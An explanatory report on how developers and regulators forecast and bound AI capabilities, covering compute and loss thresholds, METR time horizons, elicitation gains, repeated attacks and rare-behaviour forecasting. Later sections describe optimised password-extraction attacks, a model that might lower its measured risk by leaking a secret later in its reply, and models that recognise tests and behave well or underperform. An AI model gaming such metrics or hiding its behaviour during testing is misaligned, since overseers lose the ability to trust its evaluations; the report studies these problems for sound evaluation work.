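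The new experiments also show that a measured loss can be a poor guide to the loss that is achievable. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, which is reassuring for developers of very large ones. Still, a developer with a poorly tuned training method may see the loss stall, then drop abruptly when somebody fixes the method. gw explains OpenAI's curve as a similar effect on a much larger scale.

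### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to trigger extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra safety duties, but can argue that they shouldn't apply to the model.

Before training a model, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, and outsiders can estimate it. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips averaged a third of that, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Nobody could do a similar calculation for GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's private code.

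But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and better methods halve that every year. After two years it would take 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25, so a developer could train an equally dangerous model without triggering the presumption. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold to account for such improvements, but a lower threshold would also cover older, weaker models trained with the same amount of compute.

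OpenAI's models show that more compute doesn't always mean more ability. Transformer reports that earlier GPT models grew about a hundredfold with each release but that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A limit on pretraining compute set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, but not to GPT-5.

A loss limit doesn't erode in this way, because a better pretraining method produces a lower loss for the same compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes speaking personally, isn't sure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing development but thinks it much better than compute alone for this reason. The two triggers and tests of listed capabilities have quite different strengths:

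| | Training compute | Loss of the base model | Tests of listed capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know the result before training? | Yes, roughly | Only as a forecast | Only as a forecast |
| Can outsiders check it? | Roughly, from chips and training time | Not at present | Yes, with access to the model |
| Does it reflect better pretraining methods? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reflect gains from post-training? | It can count the compute but not the gain | No | Yes, for the methods testers try |
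| Can it trigger action on an unlisted capability? | Yes, but crudely | Yes, if the capability comes from pretraining | No |

A regulator could use both compute and loss by requiring developers above a compute threshold to report their loss. The threshold would have to be low enough to include developers with unusually efficient methods, since they are the most likely to reach a low loss without outsiders noticing.

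## Do trends across successive models put a bound on the risk?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the length of programming task its best model could complete grew from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to METR estimates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR tests finished models, so its measure includes gains from post-training and better elicitation as well as from pretraining. A planner who extrapolates this measure doesn't have to guess where the next gain will come from.

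### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

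chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task, 50 per cent for a two-hour task, 20 per cent for an eight-hour task and 11 per cent for a 16-hour task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes humans was a good predictor of whether AI agents would succeed at it. The paper suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This fits the arithmetic of ten-step tasks, where a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing.

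METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a particular date).

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining many published benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

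score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If *s* is 0.1, a model at 140 scores 88 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 120 and 50 per cent on one of difficulty 140. No model has to take every test. When models have nearly mastered an old benchmark, those that took both it and a harder one tie the two to the same scale.

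Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) lists scores consistent with that rate, with GPT-4o (May 2024) at 129 and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 155, a rise of 26 points in 21 months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates. This agreement suggests that METR's horizon doesn't just reflect METR's own choice of tasks, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that have scores on both scales.

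The case for trusting such trends is fairly strong. Growth stayed roughly exponential from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to models that reason at length before answering. Someone could have planned for most of this growth without foreseeing any of the inventions behind it. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and changed 53, and the doubling time since 2019 barely changed, although this is partly because METR kept the old values for the earliest models. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels.

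### What a bound looks like

METR (2026) reports three doubling times for the 50 per cent horizon. The last two columns are simple arithmetic from them.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time for a sixteenfold rise | What a one-hour horizon becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 26 months | 3.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17 months | 7 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months | 17 hours |

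The fits differ mainly in the years they cover. The longest one also mixes results from two versions of the task suite, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023.

A developer whose best model has a one-hour horizon might decide that a 16-hour horizon calls for stronger safeguards. If those safeguards take nine months to build, the developer has enough time on all three trends, provided it starts within three months. If they take 18 months, it has enough time only on the slowest trend, so it should start now and prepare to delay a release. In either case, the developer can decide what to do without knowing which trend is right.

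The developer can't conclude that the threshold is at least 12 months away. The three figures summarise past growth in different ways, and next year's growth could be faster than all of them. METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, or 14 to 21 months for a sixteenfold rise. But this interval covers how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, not the possibility that progress speeds up.

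Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is a good test case because METR put its horizon at exactly one hour. A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A planner who had extrapolated the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025 would have expected less than four hours, below the whole interval. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with other METR colleagues, had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, so a cautious planner could have allowed for faster growth. The 89-day trend gives 17 hours, a better ceiling, but METR fitted it to data that included most of that year's models.

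### Why the measure gets worse as models get better

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. Even at the fastest of METR's three rates, that is about 11 months of growth, so a planner who knew the future doubling time exactly would still be unsure of the starting point by at least that much. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

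The noise comes from a shortage of difficult tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the other 26 lengths. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has very few failures to use in estimating the 50 per cent point, and a few lucky runs can move the estimate by hours. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

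*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

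Longer tasks will help, but a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

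This may explain some of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40, so models crossed the easy stretch in that period. But the horizon kept growing quickly above 30 minutes. It rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 110 days. That is slower than the 89-day trend but much faster than the 196.5-day one, though two noisy measurements can't establish a rate.

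### Is the time horizon a ceiling?

A model with a two-hour horizon may still complete some tasks that take a person two days. In the example above, the logistic curve gives the model an 11 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task.

That 11 per cent could come from a model that occasionally succeeds on every 16-hour task, or from one that always succeeds on a ninth of them and fails on the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, look like a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an attack is among the tasks a model always completes, a low average success rate on tasks of that length does not make the attack less likely to succeed.

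A planner who wants something closer to a ceiling could estimate the task length at which success falls to 1 per cent. With *b* at 1, that length is 99 times the 50 per cent horizon, so a two-hour horizon would give a ceiling of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. This is a very loose bound, and METR has few tasks anywhere near that long, so the figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

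The opposite worry is that METR's tasks make models look more capable than they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause disasters. He criticises METR for using completion times from a small, unrepresentative sample of people, and points out that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

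This objection is strong against forecasts of mass unemployment, but for safety its strength depends on the danger. An intruder in a guarded network faces defenders who respond, and one mistake can give the intrusion away, so results on METR's tasks probably overstate a model's chances. Looking for flaws in a program on your own computer is very close to METR's kind of task, because you can try as often as you like and check automatically whether an exploit works.

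### A steady average can hide a jump

Planning for hacking risk requires a trend measured on hacking tasks. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A bank preparing for a fourfold increase would have expected it to take 16 months under the first estimate and about nine under the second. Two models then exceeded both trends, so even nine months was too long.

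Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, rose much more suddenly. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on comparable settings. Epoch's index usually rises by only about seven points in six months, and no one could have predicted the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from it.

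This is because the index's formula gives each model a single capability number. If one skill is far stronger than the others, it shows up only as a poor fit on one benchmark, and the capability number hardly changes when there are dozens of other scores to match. If no benchmark covers the skill, the index doesn't reflect it.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. In 2013, someone looking at a graph of benchmark scores might have predicted speech recognition in 2015 quite well, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The horizon for software can therefore be a very poor guide to biology, even if it is a reasonable guide to software.

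### What happens when the method changes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at about the same rate as before. A new training method can break this assumption by giving every model a one-off boost or by speeding up progress from then on.

At METR's slowest rate, a sixteenfold rise takes 26 months. Either a one-off fourfold boost or a halved doubling time would cut this to 13 months. The next sixteenfold rise would still take 26 months after a one-off boost, but only 13 if the doubling time had halved. Shortly after the change, there may be too few new models to tell which has happened.

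A trend across successive models can speed up, as Anthropic's data for 2026 suggest. METR had access to the company's internal results from August to October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the faster pace continued, a planner who had expected to need a safeguard in 18 months would need it in nine and a half.

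METR's chart includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data quite well. This is one forum user's quick analysis, but using 1.63 instead of 1.9 would change the planner's nine and a half months by a month and a half.

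Extrapolating further requires knowing why progress sped up. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If AI is doing more of the research, each model could help produce the next one sooner, and even the faster trend would underestimate future progress. Progress should slow when spending eases if money is the main cause.

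The public can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration.

### How human forecasters have done

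People can consider factors that a fitted line omits, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, but so far this hasn't made their forecasts of AI reliable.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert predicted that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) predicted 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports. METR's estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two quantities aren't quite the same, but the top of Greenblatt's range only matches the bottom of METR's.

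Forecasters have also expected too much. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, some expected dates for general AI have moved later. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had models that could by late 2026 complete tasks that take people months, measured on a scale like METR's. Naam calculates from figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times longer.

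Part of that gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each project. An expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call two hours long might take one of OpenAI's own engineers 12 minutes. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

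Yet thezvi reads METR's findings at Anthropic as showing that the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's forecast may therefore have been far too fast for the length of real tasks and slightly too slow for the speed-up of research. This suggests that a planner should check which quantity a forecast predicts before deciding whether to add or subtract a margin.

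### Would a better AI make better forecasts?

A planner could also ask a language model to forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that choosing the most capable model can be a mistake when a quantity's growth is accelerating but might break.

The researchers tested up to 30 models, ranked by the Epoch index, on several kinds of data. In one experiment, the models saw 60 steps of a growing artificial epidemic and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The epidemics then declined after a simulated public-health measure. For each forecast, a model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored the forecast by how far all five lay from the actual outcome.

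More capable models made worse forecasts on series that grew exponentially and then fell. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, on a scale from −1 (a more capable model always forecast worse) to +1 (it always forecast better). On series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The stronger models were better at spotting exponential growth, and they extended it so confidently that their high estimates ended up far above the actual values.

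The same pattern appeared in real data, including COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash and episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers had chosen these examples because the growth was known to have ended. To avoid that bias, they also used every suitable measles season in the United States from 1928 to 1962. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

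Knowing that a trend might end didn't always improve the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, then gave central estimates about seven million times too high. When the researchers told the models that the data were COVID-19 cases, the more capable models again forecast better than the less capable ones, but naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation.

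The problem did not show up on yes-or-no questions, which don't measure how far off a forecast is. In a simulated strategy game, one such question was whether a country's treasury would be larger at a later turn. Suppose the treasury holds 100 coins and two models both give a 90 per cent chance that it will grow, but one gives a high estimate of 200 coins and the other 10,000. If the treasury falls to 50, both models get the same score on the yes-or-no question, although the second model's high estimate was much further off. More capable models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse on forecasts of the actual amounts at the longest range (−0.42).

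None of these series was about AI progress, but METR's trend is exponential growth that could break, the kind of growth that caused problems in the experiments. Overestimating next year's capabilities is safer than underestimating them, though it can lead a developer to spend time on safeguards that nobody needs yet. The experiments also focused on growth that gave way to decline, so they don't show how well the models would forecast growth that speeds up, as METR's horizon did after 2024. A planner who uses a language model to forecast capabilities should ask it for a full range of outcomes at each date and record how far off those ranges turn out to be.

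## What can tests before release miss?

A developer who can't forecast a model's capabilities can still train the model and test it. Testing avoids the uncertainty of extrapolating from smaller models, and if the model does something dangerous in a test, the developer knows it can. But testers have a few weeks, a limited budget and current techniques, while the public may use the model for years. Developers therefore still have to extrapolate from their test results to what far more users could do with better techniques and more attempts.

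### Gains from tools and fine-tuning

People often find ways to get more out of a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such improvements and put them on a common scale:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to train an unimproved model that does equally well. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

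| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A fine-tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
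| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on maths, about 5 on other science | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the review were more than fivefold. If training compute grows tenfold every 1.2 years, a fivefold gain equals about 10 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 19 months. Someone could therefore get a capability out of the current generation of models that a planner expected from the next one.

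The improvements were also cheap. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so an improvement that took 1 per cent as much compute would cost $500,000, and one that took 0.01 per cent would cost $5,000. Far more people can afford these sums than can afford to train a leading model.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers build many of the same techniques into their models before testing them. The figures were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers instead of running experiments, and many of the gains were limited to narrow tasks, as when a calculator helps with arithmetic. They also didn't know how much several improvements would help when combined.

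### More computation per answer

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that allowing models more computation per task substantially raised their scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields. Many evaluations report results only at a single low computation limit, so a low score may be due more to that limit than to the model's abilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in simulated networks in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better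 with more.

AISI also found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If a model succeeded 40 per cent of the time with 1 million tokens and each doubling added 5 points, it would succeed 57 per cent of the time with 10 million and 73 per cent with 100 million. A developer could use such a curve to estimate how often the model would succeed for an attacker who can afford more tokens, though AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate the curve precisely.

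A fixed budget can also hide progress between models, because newer models tend to gain more from extra computation. If a larger budget raises an old model's score from 40 to 50 per cent and a new model's from 45 to 75, the gap between them is 5 points with the small budget and 25 with the large one. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would need for the task. A cap on tokens therefore roughly limits how long a task the model can attempt.

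More computation doesn't help when the tasks are too easy. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the results couldn't show how the models would do on longer tasks.

### Many attempts at the same thing

A developer can't work out from an average success rate alone how many problems users will solve with repeated attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The share of problems it eventually solves therefore depends on how *p* varies between them. In all three cases below, a model solves an average of 10 per cent of problems on the first attempt.

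| How the problems differ | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every problem has a 10% chance | 99.5% |
| Chances vary smoothly, with many hard problems and a few easy ones | 85% |
| A tenth of the problems always succeed and the rest never do | 10% |

The middle case uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how a probability varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit this curve to a small number of attempts and use it to forecast the results of many more. They also spend most of their attempts on the problems the model has solved least often, because it is hard to tell a difficult problem from an impossible one after only a few failures. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail ten times in a row 60 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it would almost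 certainly solve the problem at least once.

The researchers tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, using data in which models had made 10,000 attempts at each. Its predictions were closer to the true results than those of two earlier methods. One of those fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and often predicted success rates above 100 per cent. The other consistently underestimated success over many attempts, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

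The method assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. This assumption fails when an attacker uses each refusal to adjust the next request, or when an agent runs its program, sees the error and fixes it. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts than the study covered.

Large token budgets and many attempts are each expensive, and a tester may need both. If a model succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is 30 billion tokens for a single task.

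### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Clean test results can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate consistent with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
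|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

Whether 100 failures in 100 million uses are acceptable depends on the behaviour. They would be a nuisance if the model gave rude answers, but a catastrophe if it gave working recipes for a nerve agent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of each test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a harmful answer, they estimate the probability that it would. A query that got a refusal may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The forecast then takes four steps:

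1. Estimate this probability, *p*, for every query in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values can take one of three forms, and the method assumes the model's risks have the form that corresponds to a straight line.

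Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 10^−6 of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A test of 1,000 queries would very probably produce no harmful answers, but evaluators could still use it to predict that the riskiest query among 100,000 would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

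Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of full answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

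They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. As with repeated attacks, that chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

An estimate that is off by up to tenfold may still be good enough to decide whether a model needs another safeguard. The bigger limitation is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest simulated release was also at most a thousand times bigger than the test, while companies handle billions of queries a day.

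Other methods look for the failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects for the steering. If steering makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This estimates the risk of a given query with far fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding such estimates into the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. That would make the points on the line more accurate, but it wouldn't help if the test left out the riskiest kind of query.

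### When the forecast of rare behaviour is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

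The researchers used a random 44 prompts to forecast the highest risk in a larger set, and repeated this 200 times for each size of the larger set. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some set sizes. At the set size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true value, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for bigger models. In one family, the true value was 55 times the forecast for the smallest model, 5 times for the next and 246 times for the largest.

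These figures overstate the problem for a careful developer because they describe each model's worst setting and come from a test of only 44 prompts. The ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of that test, so the line reflects fairly ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones. In a separate analysis with 5,000 prompts and different measures, most of the forecasts were too high on average. But a developer can't tell from the test set alone whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

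A forecast can be too low because the test set happens to lack the riskiest kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a test of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's responses to ordinary prompts are little help in predicting its responses to these attacks, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can work.

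So they changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, used the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast error. They blocked any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk, to keep the training from improving the forecast by making the model riskier.

The new training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't seen in training. Ordinary safety training, which only tries to lower the risk, cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the model far less likely to reveal the password. But in a simple game where an agent had to avoid traps, the new training improved the forecast no more than ordinary training did.

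Results were weaker on the real toxic prompts. The first attempts damaged the models so badly that they mostly replied with asterisks. With a gentler version, a 600-million-parameter model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

This is a promising idea, but nobody has shown that it works on a leading model. The largest model in the fine-tuning experiments had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a large collection of risky prompts. A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the fine-tuned model leaked it in none.

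### Capabilities that no test covers

All of these methods need someone to define what counts as a failure. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a general framework for testing dangerous capabilities, with a separate module for each area of risk. They used it to compare 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks, and tried it with three models on cybersecurity. The framework makes it easier to add new areas, but its coverage "depends entirely on the modules supplied", and it leaves out agents that work on their own for long periods.

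Skilled testers can also explore a model without a list, which lets them notice things nobody asked them to look for and follow up on anything odd. But a hundred testers working a 40-hour week spend only 4,000 hours in total. If a million people each use the model for an hour on release day, they will spend 250 times as long with it.

Testers could at least estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching fish twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and the same method could work for abilities. Suppose one team finds 20 unexpected abilities, a second team working separately finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, and the teams have found 23 of them. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and the teams have found 32.

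This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy-to-spot abilities. It also can't count abilities that depend on a tool neither team has or a technique nobody has invented. Some abilities are also hard to recognise, since it may take a chemist to see that a strange-looking procedure would work.

Using AI to explore a model would allow many more hours of testing, but somebody still has to judge the results. Jin and colleagues compared a language model's judgments with those of three human experts. The language model ranked the answers in roughly the same order, but its scores averaged 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. They therefore trust it to compare models but not to measure how dangerous any one model is.

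### Models that recognise a test

A clean test result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model would misbehave in some situation, and runs a test that would catch such a model 90 per cent of the time. If the result is clean, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if such a model would recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent. If it would always recognise the test, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many clean results the developer gets.

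This also undermines the estimates for rare behaviour, because a bound of 3/*n* applies only to situations that the model treats like the test. If a model did worse than it could in a test, the capability results would be too low as well. A bad result is still informative, because a model that completes a dangerous task during a test is able to do it, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals but would act on different ones in other circumstances. Examining the mechanisms inside a model could provide evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves in a test, but Barez and colleagues say it isn't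 yet clear whether current methods are good enough for this.

### What testing does settle

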